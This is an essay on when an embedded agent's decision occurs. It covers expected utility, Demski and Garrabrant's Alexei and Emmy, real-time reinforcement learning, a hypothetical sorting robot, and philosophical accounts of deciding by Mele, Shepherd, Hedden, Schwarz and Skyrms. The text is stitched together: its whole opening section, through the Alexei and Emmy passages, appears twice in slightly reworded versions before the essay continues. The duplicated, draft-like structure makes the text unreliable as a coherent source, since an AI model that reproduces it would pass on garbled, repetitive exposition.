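# When an embedded agent decides: the decision point in physical and computational agents

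## The standard picture of a decision point, and what embedding removes

A decision point is the moment, or the node in a model, at which an agent chooses one of several open options. Decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants, starts from such points, and so do most designs for artificial agents. Both usually place the agent outside the world it acts on. The agent observes that world, works out which option is best and then acts. But all actual agents, including people, chess computers and warehouse robots, are embedded agents. They are parts of the environments they reason about and act on, and are made of the same kind of parts as everything around them. Their deliberation is a series of physical or computational events, which presumably includes their choice and their act, and it is hard to say which of these events is the decision.

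### Options, outcomes and the best choice

In its simplest form the standard picture has a set of options, a function V that gives each option a score, and a rule that returns the option with the highest score. The usual notation for the rule is arg max:

a* = arg max V(a), over all actions a in the set.

Much of decision theory concerns what V should be when the agent is unsure how the world is. The orthodox answer is expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), revised in 2025, sets out its best-known version, which Leonard Savage published in 1954. Savage separated states of the world, which the agent cannot control and is uncertain about, from outcomes, which the agent cares about. An act f is then a function from states to outcomes, and its expected utility is

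U(f) = Σᵢ u(f(sᵢ)) · P(sᵢ),

where P(sᵢ) is the agent's probability for state sᵢ and u(f(sᵢ)) is the value of the outcome that the act yields in that state. The encyclopedia's example is a stroll with or without an umbrella. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a very comfortable stroll is worth 10, a comfortable one with the umbrella 8 and a miserable wet one 0, and that the chance of rain is 30%. Leaving the umbrella at home scores 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Taking it scores 8 whatever the weather, so the agent takes it.

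The formula has no term for the time or effort the calculation takes. It also doesn't require every "option" to be something the agent could do. Savage's theorem requires preferences over all functions from states to outcomes, including one that nobody could perform because it yields a miserable wet stroll even when it does not rain.

Decision theorists represent a sequence of choices as a tree. Homer's Ulysses must first choose whether to have himself tied to the mast. If he sails free, he faces a second choice at the sirens' island, where he can stay or go home. He would most like to sail free and then go home, but he predicts that the song will change what he wants. A "sophisticated" Ulysses, as the literature calls him, therefore gives probability 1 to his staying on the island, and chooses the mast. At the start of the voyage, he treats the island node as a fact about his future self,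 which he forecasts as he would the weather. If he reaches the island, the same node is a decision point with two open branches. This causes little trouble when he forecasts and chooses at different times, but an agent that can forecast its present choice has to treat the same node as both a fact to forecast and a decision to make.

Agent designs repeat the choice in a loop. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the form used in most of reinforcement learning (learning from rewards). At each step t, the agent receives a state Sₜ and selects an action Aₜ. One step later, it receives a reward and a new state, with probabilities that depend only on Sₜ and Aₜ. The steps can be any successive stages of deciding and acting, and need not be intervals of clock time. Because state and action carry the same subscript, the computation that turns one into the other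 has no duration in the model. This simplification is reasonable for a board game, but it leaves out the time an embedded agent takes to decide.

### Alexei and Emmy

Demski and Garrabrant (2019) contrast two characters in *Embedded Agency*. The first, Alexei, plays a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so to him the game is a function that takes in button presses and outputs pixels. He can hold the entire game in his head, and he never has to think about himself, because he is not part of the game. To choose well, he compares the possible inputs and picks the one that leads to the most reward.

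Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI is a mathematical version of Alexei. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives each program of length ℓ the weight 2^(−ℓ), so that shorter programs count for more, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward under those weights. AIXI is not computable, so it could not be part of any of the computable environments it considers, or, as Demski and Garrabrant put it, the agent consists of a different and more powerful sort of stuff.

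Emmy plays real life. Her environment contains her, so she has no function that she can feed one input after another. Her action is another fact about the environment, like the position of a chair. She can reason about that fact, but she will only ever take one action, and Demski and Garrabrant find it unclear what it means for her to "choose" one that is better than the rest. They claim that nobody has a theory of how she does it, although people and machines evidently choose all the time.

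It is hard for Emmy to list her options, work out what follows from each, and take the best, because she cannot observe how the world would depend on her action. She observes only a world in which she does one thing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both men worked on the problem, explains in the web version of the essay that anyone who states a decision problem has already divided the world into an agent and a remainder with an agent-shaped hole, and can then try different agents in the hole. Making that division is most of the difficulty, and the person posing the problem does it from outside. I see no reason to call this a proof that choice is an illusion, and MIRI does not call it one.

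## The standard picture of a decision point, and what embedding removes

A decision point is the moment, or the node in a model, at which an agent has several options open and after which it has chosen one. Decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants, starts from such points, and so do most designs for artificial agents. Both usually place the agent outside the world it acts on. In this picture, the agent observes the world, works out which option is best and then acts. But all actual agents, including people, chess computers and warehouse robots, are embedded, which means that they are parts of the environments they reason about and act on, and are made of the same kind of parts as everything around them. Their deliberation, choices and acts are all physical or computational events, and it is surprisingly hard to say which of these events is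 the decision.

### Options, outcomes and the best choice

In its simplest form the standard picture has a set of options, a function V that gives each option a score, and a rule that returns the option with the highest score. The usual notation for the rule is arg max:

a* = arg max V(a), over all actions a in the set.

Much of decision theory concerns what V should be when the agent is unsure how the world is. The orthodox answer is expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), revised in 2025, sets out its best-known version, which Leonard Savage published in 1954. Savage separated states of the world, which the agent cannot control and is uncertain about, from outcomes, which the agent cares about. An act f is then a function from states to outcomes, and its expected utility is

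U(f) = Σᵢ u(f(sᵢ)) · P(sᵢ),

where P(sᵢ) is the agent's probability for state sᵢ and u(f(sᵢ)) is the value of the outcome that the act yields in that state. The encyclopedia's example is a stroll with or without an umbrella. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a very comfortable stroll is worth 10, a comfortable one with the umbrella 8 and a miserable wet one 0, and that the chance of rain is 30%. Leaving the umbrella at home scores 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Taking it scores 8 whatever the weather, so the agent takes it.

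The formula has no term for the time or effort the calculation takes. It also allows an "option" to be something the agent could not do. Savage's theorem, for example, assumes preferences over all functions from states to outcomes, including one that yields a miserable wet stroll even when it does not rain, which nobody could perform.

Decision theorists draw a sequence of choices as a tree. Homer's Ulysses must first choose whether to have his crew tie him to the mast. If he sails free, he must choose again at the sirens' island, where he can stay or go home. He would most like to sail free and then go home, but he predicts that the song will change what he wants. A "sophisticated" Ulysses, in the literature's term, therefore gives probability 1 to his staying on the island if he sails free, and chooses the mast. The island node is a decision point with two open branches for Ulysses when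 he is there, but at the start of the voyage he treats it as a fact about his future self to be forecast. These two readings cause little trouble when the forecast and the choice happen at different times, but an agent that can forecast its present choice has to hold both at once.

Agent designs repeat the choice in a loop. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the form common in reinforcement learning (learning from rewards). At each step t, the agent receives a state Sₜ and selects an action Aₜ. One step later it receives a reward and a new state, whose probabilities depend only on Sₜ and Aₜ. State and action share the same subscript, so the model treats the computation that selects the action as taking no time. The steps can be any successive stages of deciding and acting, not only intervals of clock time. This simplification is reasonable for a board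 game, but it leaves out the time an embedded agent takes to decide.

### Alexei and Emmy

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two characters, one of whom, Alexei, plays a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so to him it is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold the entire game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. To choose well, he compares the possible inputs and picks the one that leads to the most reward.

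AIXI, a theoretical agent due to Marcus Hutter, is a mathematical version of Alexei. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate and gives each program of length ℓ the weight 2^(−ℓ), so that shorter programs count for more. It then picks the action with the highest expected total reward under those weights. Because AIXI itself is not computable, it could not be part of any of these computable environments.

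Emmy's environment contains her, so she has no function into which she can feed one input after another. Her action is a fact about the environment, like the position of a chair. She can reason about that fact, but she will only ever take one action. Demski and Garrabrant find it unclear what it means for her to "choose" an action that is better than the rest, and they do not claim to know how she does it.

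Telling Emmy to list her options, work out what follows from each, and take the best relies on a separation between her and the rest of the world. In its web version of the essay, MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that anyone who states a decision problem has already made this separation, and can then try different agents in the same position. Making it is most of what solving the problem requires, and the person posing the problem does it from outside. Emmy cannot observe how the world would depend on her action, because she only observes a world in which she does one thing. This doesn't prove that choice is an illusion, and MIRI doesn't claim that it does. Agents plainly do something in the real world when they decide, and the puzzle is to explain what they do.

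### What Emmy lacks

The line between Alexei and his game is a Cartesian boundary, which only observations cross going in and only actions cross going out. Yudkowsky's 2016 wiki entry *Cartesian agent-environment boundary* gives two examples of violations. A psychedelic mushroom changes how the person who eats it thinks, as well as what he sees, and an anvil that an agent drops on its own head ends its thinking. Neither can happen to AIXI, because its policy, the rule for what it does in each situation, stays the same whatever the environment does. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls AIXI a Cartesian dualist for this reason. The boundary also lets us say that the agent has decided by the time its action crosses it.

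Someone has to choose the boundary between an embedded agent and its environment, and it can go in several places. Sutton and Barto put anything the agent cannot change at will outside it, so a robot's motors and a person's muscles count as environment. In an exercise about driving, they ask whether there is any fundamental reason to describe the driver's actions as movements of the pedals and steering wheel, tyre torques, muscle twitches, or choices of where to go. Each description puts the action at a slightly different time. The choice of boundary can also affect the optimal value function, which gives the best reward attainable from each state. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, points out that this function is not unique, because it varies with whether a pre-processing step counts as part of the agent or the environment.

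Other descriptions draw no line between agent and environment. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) includes a joint model in which actions and observations form a single process that runs with no real input from outside. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) treats the environment as a computation that also simulates the agent. In such descriptions, an action is just the next thing that happens. Some agents, however, have a boundary because engineers built one. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes language-model agents as a learned core that a symbolic interface joins to an engineered runtime, and a crossing of that interface can have a timestamp. But the core still runs on hardware in the same world as everything else, and other agents in that world may resemble it. *Embedded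 Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that AIXI fails in the case of similar agents, because its class of environments excludes any that contain a second AIXI. Demski and Garrabrant ask whether two robots that run the same code after the same experiences should each act as though its decision steered both.

Emmy's options are less secure than Alexei's too. If she knows her own workings well enough to infer that she will do A, she gives probability 0 to doing B. The common way to score B is by the probability of a good result G given B, and that now breaks down:

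P(G | B) = P(G and B) / P(B) = 0/0.

In Demski and Garrabrant's five-and-ten problem, an agent takes the smaller of two banknotes because of what it has proved about itself. This is a more persistent form of the same difficulty. Few agents know this much about themselves, and for the others every option stays open in the sense that they cannot yet rule it out. It is still disputed whether an option must also be open in some further sense, given how the world already is.

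Finally, Alexei's game can stand still while he thinks. Demski and Garrabrant do not list time among the marks of embedded agents, but reinforcement learning researchers have studied it. Ramstedt and Pal (2019), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, objected that researchers often use the standard loop as if the environment did not change during action selection, and that experimenters make this seem true by pausing the simulation or making selection very fast. Their framework gives the agent exactly one time step to choose. Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Time to Think*, let the agent pick its own delay, and describe the agent as a procedure that runs in time rather than a function from states to actions. In their version of Pac-Man, a fast "reflex" network supplies a move in every frame while a slower search looks for a better one. If the search takes four frames,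 the agent makes three reflex moves before the search finishes. Choosing how long to think is also a decision that takes time, but Muppidi and colleagues keep that time negligible by using a small, fast network to make the choice.

*Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) measures how much an agent's performance depends on the assumption that the world stands still while it decides. In the ordinary loop, the program waits for the agent to finish reasoning and choose an action before it updates the world. In the real-time loop, it waits a fixed interval, then applies the agent's action if one is ready and a null action if not, so an agent that has not yet chosen still affects the next state by default. The researchers trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on the games Frogger and Snake in the ordinary loop, then ran it in the real-time loop with the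 interval counted in tokens (the chunks of text a model produces). When the interval shrank from 400 tokens to 50, the model lost at least 97% of its reward. On Snake at 50 tokens, it earned 0.02 on the tasks it had practised, against 0.55 for a version that had learned in real time. Two simple games and one small model cannot show how large the effect is in general, but they do show that the still world is a substantive assumption, although the real-time loop becomes the ordinary one again when the interval is long enough.

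### Four moments and a sorting robot

Poole and Mackworth's textbook chapter *Agents and Environments* distinguishes the command a controller issues from the action that follows. A household program may order 12 rolls of toilet paper at $2.10 and get none, because the shop has run out or the price has changed since the program decided to buy. In the chapter, an agent can also observe and act at the same time, but only if the time steps are long enough. With finer steps, events that the standard loop places at one instant happen at different times.

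At least four different times could count as the time of the decision. Determination is the earliest time at which the facts fix what the agent will choose. Settling is the time after which further considerations or evidence no longer change the choice. A third candidate is the time when the agent becomes aware of its choice or records it. The point of no return is the time after which nothing can stop the action.

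A hypothetical robot drops parcels into a left or a right bin. Its camera sends a stream of frames, and each frame moves a running score towards one bin or the other. When the score crosses a threshold, the program stops reading frames and returns the winning bin. The program was written last year and contains no randomness, so the result for this particular stream was already fixed then.

| Clock time | Event | What can still change just afterwards |
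|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The robot starts comparing the bins | Which bin wins, if later frames differ |
| 3.1 s | The score crosses the threshold for "left" | Whether the result reaches the arm |
| 3.2 s | The program writes "left" to the output register | Whether the arm completes the movement |
| 3.5 s | The last chance to halt the arm passes | Only what the log will contain |
| 3.6 s | The log entry appears | Nothing about where this parcel goes |

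The program fixes a result for every possible stream, but its code doesn't specify which parcel will come down the belt today. The program and the parcel together fix the choice, so the engineers did not already make it last year. If the parcel lies still under steady light, both are in place by 0 s, and the choice is determined before any comparing begins. If one counts the complete state of a deterministic universe among the facts, this choice and every other have been determined for as long as the universe has existed. The date of determination therefore depends on which facts one counts, and if one counts the complete state, that date no longer distinguishes one decision from another.

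The crossing at 3.1 s is a better candidate for the decision point. A frame showing a torn label might change the result at 3.0 s but cannot at 3.15 s, so this is where the robot settles. Still, an engineer picked the threshold. A lower one might have produced the same answer at 2.4 s from less evidence, and most of the movement towards "left" may have happened before 2 s. Someone who regards the whole climb as the decision will see the crossing as only its last step.

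At 3.2 s other components can read the result for the first time. This is the action Aₜ of the textbook loop if the Cartesian boundary is drawn at the register, but the action comes later if the boundary is at the gripper. For a supervisor with a hand on the stop button, the time that matters is 3.5 s. A better brake would move that time to 3.55 s without changing the comparison, which suggests that it depends more on the arm than on the choice. The log has the weakest claim to mark the decision, since the robot would sort just as well with logging switched off. Yet an investigator would read the log the next day, and would date the choice from it to half a second after the robot settled.

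These moments need not come in this order. If the belt carries the parcel past the left bin at 3.0 s, the robot loses the option of choosing "left" before the score reaches any threshold. Something similar happens in real robots. According to *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), one pass through a model that turns images and instructions into movements takes 50 to 300 milliseconds, while the joints need new targets at least 50 times a second. The model therefore plans movements in chunks of half a second to two seconds, and the robot executes one chunk while the model computes the next. In one method, the software freezes the actions that the robot will execute during the computation and plans only what follows them. When the computation starts, the frozen actions are still in the future, but the computation can't change them.

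### Five views

One view is that deciding is an event, so one of the robot's clock times is the right one, and the task is to find out which and why. A second view is that deciding is the whole process from 0 s onwards, and no moment in it is more the decision than any other. A third places the decision point in the model somebody uses to describe the robot, as in Cartesian frames, a formalism that starts by representing an agent as a set of options it can freely choose among. A fourth identifies the decision with the output of the computation, which is the same for every machine that runs this program on this input. That output belongs to logical time, which orders things by what depends on what rather than by the clock. The last view is that deciding means finding out what one will do, so a robot decides only if it has some estimate of its own next move and becomes certain of that move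 by deliberating.

They disagree about whether the robot could have known at 2 s that it would pick the left bin, and whether it would still have been choosing if it had known. They also disagree about whether any physical device can guarantee an answer by a deadline when the two bins score almost the same. They differ on whether brains and language models show anything like the crossing at 3.1 s and, if so, how long before the person's report or the model's written answer it comes. Finally, they disagree about what is different about the robot once it has decided, apart from the options it has lost.

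## The view that deciding is an event at a time

People often know roughly when they decided something. *Deciding as Intentional Action* (Shepherd 2014) gives the example of the basketball player Magic Johnson, who had an open shot with six seconds left in a 1987 final. He was a little far from the basket and it was too early, so he decided not to shoot. Four seconds later, and much closer, he took a hook shot. Before he decided, he had no definite idea what to do with the ball, and a moment later he intended to hold on to it. On the event view, that change was his decision, and the thinking before it and the run towards the basket after it were not part of it.

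### Forming an intention

The philosopher of action Alfred Mele gave this view its widely adopted form. In *Free Will, Moral Responsibility, and Scientific Epiphenomenalism* (2018), he defines deciding to do something as a momentary action of forming an intention to do it. The intention arises in that action, not after it. It can be an intention to do something immediately, like answering a knock at the door, or later, like writing a blurb for a friend's book tomorrow.

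On Mele's definition, a person can intend to do something without having decided to do it, because a decision is a response to uncertainty about what to do. When Mele unlocked his office door one morning, he intended to unlock it but had not been at all uncertain about what to do, so he acquired the intention passively, without making a decision. Someone who has eaten in the same café every Friday for a year may likewise intend to go this Friday without ever having decided to.

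The definition also explains how deliberation ends. Reasoning about what to do could nearly always continue, and a person can judge an option best and still not take it, or decide against it, so the decision is distinct from the end of the reasoning. The definition also identifies something a person can be responsible for. Wanting chocolate cake happens to a person, whereas resolving to eat a slice seems to be something she does. If so, we can ask what she knew when she resolved to do something, and can blame her for a cruel plan that she never had the chance to carry out.

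A person who has formed an intention can still drop it. Mele wrote in 1992, as quoted in a review of his later book *Aspects of Agency*, that someone who decides enters a state of being settled upon doing the thing, or upon trying to. Being settled in this sense is weaker than settling as defined earlier, which rules out a later change of mind. People usually do not form an intention and settle in the stronger sense at the same moment, but the sorting robot forms its result and settles at once because it stops reading frames.

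### Control at the moment of deciding

Intentions normally guide actions. Once Johnson intended a hook shot, he had a definite idea of how the movement should go and what would count as success, and he controlled his arm by making it fit that idea. But before he decided, he intended only to decide what to do, and that intention doesn't favour one option over another. Shepherd asks how people can control what they decide if their intentions don't specify it until they have decided. He borrows Jenann Ismael's image of someone trying to follow a path in the sand that her own footsteps are making.

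An agent's existing preferences don't explain her control over what she decides. Shepherd points to work by Franz Dietrich and Christian List, in which a person's ranking of her options depends on the reasons that motivate her at the time. Deliberating can change those reasons. When she pictures one option vividly, she may notice something she had missed, or find that the option disgusts her. A standing desire to do what is best doesn't explain her control either, because she still has to work out what is best, and the same question arises about her control over that answer. Hugh McCann proposed that anyone who decides intends, in that very act, to decide exactly as she does, but an intention that forms with the decision cannot have guided her to it.

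Some philosophers conclude that decisions are not actions. Galen Strawson describes most decisions as a kind of rational reflex, and Wayne Wu is open to the view that they are the automatic end of a deliberation that the agent does control. On either view, a decision can still happen at a particular time, as a sneeze does, but it is not something the agent does at that time. Much of Mele's explanation of responsibility would then no longer hold.

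In *Deciding*, Mele (2021) accepts that ordinary decisions are unusual in one respect, since a person can intentionally decide to do A without having intended to decide on A. He argues that some other kinds of action share this feature. If so, the missing prior intention doesn't prevent decisions from being actions, although this doesn't explain where the person's control over the decision comes from.

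Shepherd's explanation starts with deliberation, which he treats as a skilled activity. In his example, a man facing a wall of milk jugs wants both to enjoy whole milk and to lose weight, and he may or may not remember promising his wife that he would stop buying it. He intends to decide what to buy. That intention starts and sustains his search for relevant considerations, and it includes a commitment to end the search at some point.

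Shepherd then draws an analogy with dancing, taken from Randolph Clarke. Sue is improvising to the Grateful Dead when she swivels her hips. She did not plan the swivel, but she does it intentionally, because her intention to dance and her perception of the music together trigger a movement she has practised. Someone deliberating can also use practised operations, such as imagining, comparing and hypothesising, when they seem useful. Shepherd suggests that forming an intention is another of these operations. Being able to do it at will would be valuable, since people often discover that they have run out of time to deliberate.

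Something still has to trigger the decision at the right moment and give it the right content. According to Shepherd, the agent attends to one of the plans she has in mind, or to a reason for it, and recognises that deciding on that plan is appropriate. Her general intention to decide what to do then produces a new, specific intention, which takes its content from the plan, so the general intention doesn't have to contain the answer beforehand.

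Shepherd argues that people control mental operations much as they control their limbs. As evidence, he cites neurofeedback experiments in which participants learned to change their own brain activity while seeing or hearing a live signal of it. Some learned to control the firing rates of neurons in the medial temporal cortex. These results suggest that the two kinds of control share mechanisms. They are weaker evidence about deciding, because in Shepherd's account most of the selecting happens when one plan strikes the agent as appropriate, and learning to raise a signal on a screen is not much like controlling which plan seems appropriate. Strawson could accept every step of this account and still call the last one a reflex. Shepherd replies that his opponents already count imagining and comparing as actions, so they need a special reason to exclude the next operation. This seems fair,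 but it makes the decision continuous with the deliberation it ends, and so gives less support to the idea that deciding is quite different from deliberating.

Shepherd also accepts that, on this account, an intention that comes without any deliberation is not an action, however important it is. He softens this by allowing deliberation to be very short. A person facing two equally good options may need only to notice that they are equal and that it doesn't matter which she takes.

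### Looking after the decision

Soteriou, in *Determining the Future*, agrees that we do not first decide to make the decisions we make, but thinks it is a mistake to look for agency only in a decision's causes. He asks instead what changes afterwards. If a woman decides to visit an island tomorrow, she then makes her other plans on the assumption that she will go. Her belief about when the tide will come in also limits her plans, but she may give up that belief only if her evidence changes, whereas she may give up the assumption about the visit whenever she changes her mind.

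Her evidence still limits what she can decide, since she can't plan a crossing she knows the tide will prevent. Within those limits, she treats the assumption as one she has to make true by acting. She has to remember to go, whereas if she had only predicted her visit, she could wait for it to happen. This is different from remembering that she decided to go, which she could do years later or after cancelling.

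Yesterday's decision therefore governs what she does today only if she continues to treat it as having that authority. If she does, Soteriou argues, she makes it true that she determined her own conduct when she decided. The decision still happened yesterday, but whether it was an exercise of agency depends partly on later events, much as a goal scored in the tenth minute becomes the winning goal only when the match ends.

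This account fits long-range plans better than some cases in which the agent dies soon after deciding. If the woman decides at noon and dies a second later, before she has made any use of the decision, she seems to have decided as actively as anyone who survives. Soteriou counts planning around the visit as acting on the decision, which reduces this difficulty but doesn't quite remove it. Shepherd's account avoids it, because everything he requires has already happened by noon. How long an intention lasts and what is wrong with dropping it are questions about the state that follows a decision more than about the act of deciding.

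### Options as decisions

The standard picture takes the set of options as given, and according to *Options as mentalia* (2026), there is little philosophical work on where that set comes from.

*Options as mentalia* connects the question with moral responsibility and the philosophy of economics. The question also matters in practice to anybody who uses expected utility, because the formula can score any proposition, even one that nobody can now choose. For example, it would give a very high score to the proposition that someone discovered a cure for cancer two weeks ago.

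Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, sets three requirements for options. The agent must be able to take the option, she must believe that she can, and anyone with the same beliefs and desires must have the same options. His main example is Jane, a hiker who comes to a raging creek. She could ford it, but she seriously doubts that she could.

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that getting across is worth 10 to her, being swept away −100 and turning back 0, and that she gives herself a 60% chance of getting across if she tries. If "ford the creek" is an option, its score is 10, because fording includes reaching the other side and the probability of being swept away given that she fords it is zero. The formula ignores the very thing she is worried about. If the option is "decide to ford the creek", the score is

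0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−100) = −34,

and she should turn back. Hedden then imagines a twin with the same beliefs and desires whose own creek is impassable. If fording were an option for Jane alone, the two women might be required to do different things, although neither could tell which of them she was.

Hedden concludes that an agent's options at a time are all and only the decisions she can make at that time. Both women can decide to ford. He uses Michael Bratman's account as an illustration. On that account, a person can make any decision she doesn't believe would be ineffective, so what she can decide depends only on her beliefs.

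The effects of the decision itself also count. Hedden describes someone who would like to miss church and believes that God punishes people who decide to stay away, but not people who oversleep. Staying at home might score well if she thinks she would probably do it by oversleeping. Deciding to stay at home scores badly, and it is the only one of the two she can choose. In another case, a professor can accept an invitation to write an article but believes he would never get round to writing it. His best course over the coming months is to accept and write, but he should now decide to decline. Hedden evaluates only the decisions the agent can make now, so he treats the later writing as something to predict, much as Ulysses predicts what he would do once he heard the sirens.

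### The marksman and the robot

Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, thinks Hedden is on the right track but that moving the options inside the agent does not remove the original difficulties. Schwarz uses Richard Jeffrey's example of a marksman who adjusts his rifle to the wind. The marksman has fine control over his posture and is in effect choosing among thousands of slightly different settings of his joints. The description "He decides to shoot at the target" covers all of them. A description of the exact forces in his joints would pick out one, but he does not know that he is choosing it.

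Standard models raise another problem because they assume that an agent becomes certain of whatever option she chooses. Raising an arm then cannot be an option, since her muscles may have just stopped working. But she can also be unsure what she decided, or whether she really decided at all, and Schwarz sees nothing in her evidence that conclusively rules out these doubts. Nothing internal to her guarantees that she is able to decide, either, since a demon watching her brain might strike her down whenever she was about to choose left. Hedden answers that the demands of rationality do not apply to someone obstructed in this way.

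Schwarz builds his alternative from the design of a robot. Its decision module sends one of several motor commands, and each command puts the robot into what he calls a control state, whose function is to direct behaviour in line with the agent's beliefs and desires. For each control state X, he adds an item X* to the things the robot assigns probabilities to. X* works like a label, connected to X only by a mechanism that reliably produces X when the robot chooses X*. It doesn't describe the command, the circuitry or the movement.

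The robot learns what is likely to happen when it chooses each label. It might start by assigning a 90% probability to moving left if it chooses X*, and 10% to staying where it is. If it then finds that the floor is slippery, it can lower the 90% without changing its list of options. Choosing makes it certain of X*, but not of any ordinary fact about its body or surroundings. Schwarz proposes that human choice has the same structure, and that the marksman has thousands of such labels but cannot put any of them into words.

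This division is attractive for an embedded agent because the control state is a physical state like any other, while the label under which the agent chooses it is not a claim about physics. But Schwarz does not resolve the demon case. He restricts decision theory to agents who fully control their decisions, and admits that this sets aside possible counterexamples. In a machine, a faulty circuit could create such a case without a demon, by producing the control state for "right" whenever the program chose "left".

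### An instant or a short interval

Hedden calls decisions "instantaneous or near-instantaneous", and Koon (2020), in *Options Must Be External*, shows that the difference between the two matters. For any person at any moment, there could be an exact mental duplicate who dies immediately afterwards, perhaps hit by a bus she hasn't seen. No finite being can carry out even a mental act in an instant, so the duplicate can't make any decision and therefore has no options. But if people with the same mental states must have the same options, the original person has none either, and neither does anyone else.

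Hedden has said elsewhere that ideally rational agents would need no time to meet the demands of rationality. Koon answers that the argument leaves people with nothing to choose, rather than merely making them imperfect. He gives up the requirement that options depend on mental states alone. He proposes that an option specifies what the agent will do, over a short interval, with every muscle and mental faculty she controls, and that new options open when she first becomes able to change some part of this. He acknowledges that this produces an enormous number of options, though the marksman example suggests that a theory of inner decisions would need as many.

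The same argument applies to the sorting robot. At 3.05 seconds it may be in the same internal state as another robot whose power is about to fail, and only one of them will return a bin. Its change of state also takes time, because the voltages in a register do not change instantly. We can still date the change. Mele's explanations of responsibility, drifting and the end of deliberation all work if forming an intention takes a tenth of a second. They require only that the interval be short compared with the deliberation, and that the agent be clearly undecided at the start and clearly intending something at the end.

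Identifying which physical change counts as the decision is harder. *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* (2026) defines commitment to an intention as the transition from several candidate intentions to one that the agent selects and maintains. The robot roughly fits this definition between 3.1 and 3.2 seconds, when "left" replaces two competing possibilities and begins to control the arm. A thermostat that clicks on does not fit it, because it never compares alternatives. Shepherd would also require, among other things, that a goal of reaching a decision guide the comparison and that the agent give something like attention to the winning plan. The robot's stopping rule only faintly resembles such a goal. Soteriou's account excludes the robot because a machine that cannot reconsider has no commitment to maintain. A robot that kept "left" while new frames arrived, and arranged its other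 movements around it, would come closer to qualifying.

A gradual change is a more serious problem for the event view than a short one. *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* also describes, in computational terms, an agent that evaluates candidate policies and becomes less uncertain until a commitment stabilises. If the uncertainty falls smoothly, the time of the decision depends on how much stability we require, just as the time of the robot's decision depends on where an engineer set the threshold. Neural recordings can help establish whether brains change abruptly enough to avoid this problem.

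Mele (2024), in *Libertarianism, decision-making, and a point of no return*, imagines the discovery of a point of no return for any particular decision, a time after which the agent will make that decision and no other. This would trouble philosophers who think that a free agent must be able to do something else right up to the moment she decides. But the decision itself would still happen later, when the agent forms the intention, even though its cause came earlier.

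## The view that deciding is a process with no privileged moment

The process view counts the whole course of deliberation as the decision, so it can accommodate a gradual change of mind without identifying a moment of decision.

The most exact version comes from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, in *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990). He starts from the idea that deliberation produces evidence. An agent who works out that one option looks best also learns something about what she will probably do. This can change what her options are worth, for example if somebody has tried to predict her choice. She then has to evaluate the options again, which changes her expectations again. Rules that describe these changes step by step are called deliberation dynamics. They require the agent to have act credences, which are probabilities for her own acts. Some philosophers think a deliberating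 agent cannot have these.

### Death in Damascus

Allan Gibbard and William Harper published the standard example in 1978. A man must either stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo. Death has predicted which city he will choose and is waiting there. The man knows Death predicts extremely well. Surviving is worth 1 to him and dying is worth 0.

Let p be his act credence for going to Aleppo. Since he trusts the prediction, p is also his probability that Death is waiting there. Skyrms uses causal decision theory, which scores an act by what it would bring about, given what the agent now believes about things he can't affect, such as where Death is. Going to Aleppo is therefore worth 1 − p, and staying in Damascus is worth p. So the more the man expects to end up in one city, the more the other is worth to him.

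He could just take whichever city looks better now. Pacuit (2012), in *Models of Strategic Reasoning*, a set of lectures that covers Skyrms's book, gives the argument against this. It would be incoherent for an agent to stop while she thinks there is some chance that further feedback will lead her to a different decision. So she should only become somewhat more confident that she will take the better option, and then look again. Skyrms's main rule for doing this is

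new p(A) = (k · p(A) + cov(A)) / (k + sum of cov over all the acts).

Here cov(A), the "covetability" of A, is the amount by which the value of A exceeds the value of the status quo, or zero if it doesn't. The value of the status quo is the average value of the options, weighted by the agent's current act credences. A higher k means a more cautious agent, which takes smaller steps.

Suppose that the man starts at p = 0.9 and that k = 10. Aleppo is worth 0.1 and Damascus 0.9, and the status quo is worth 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Only Damascus beats it, by 0.72. His new credence for Aleppo is therefore

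(10 × 0.9 + 0) / (10 + 0.72) = 0.840.

He now has slightly less reason to prefer Damascus, so the next step is smaller.

| Round | Credence for Aleppo | Amount by which Damascus beats the status quo |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.720 |
| 1 | 0.840 | 0.570 |
| 2 | 0.794 | 0.467 |
| 10 | 0.630 | 0.164 |
| 20 | 0.563 | 0.071 |

At p = 0.5 both cities are worth 0.5, neither beats the status quo, and the rule leaves his credences as they are. This is a deliberational equilibrium, a state that more deliberation would not change. But a man who starts at 0.9 gets there only in the limit. Near 0.5, each round removes about a twentieth of the remaining distance, so there is always some left. Even if he did reach 0.5, he could not use that number to choose a city.

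### Many routes to the same equilibrium

The path depends heavily on details that have little to do with the man's reasons. Skyrms requires only that a rule "seek the good". Such a rule may raise the credence of an act only if the act beats the status quo, and it must raise the combined credence of all the acts that do. All such rules have the same equilibria, as Pacuit notes, but they move toward them at different speeds.

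Harper's *Dynamic Deliberation* (1993) mostly uses another of Skyrms's rules, the Darwin dynamic, which comes from evolutionary game theory. It multiplies the credence in each act by the value of the act divided by the value of the status quo. For the man at 0.9 this gives 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.18 = 0.5, so he reaches equilibrium in one round, as he would from any starting point short of certainty. If he is already certain of Aleppo, the Darwin dynamic leaves him certain, whereas the first rule lowers his credence from 1 to about 0.91, so he is undecided again.

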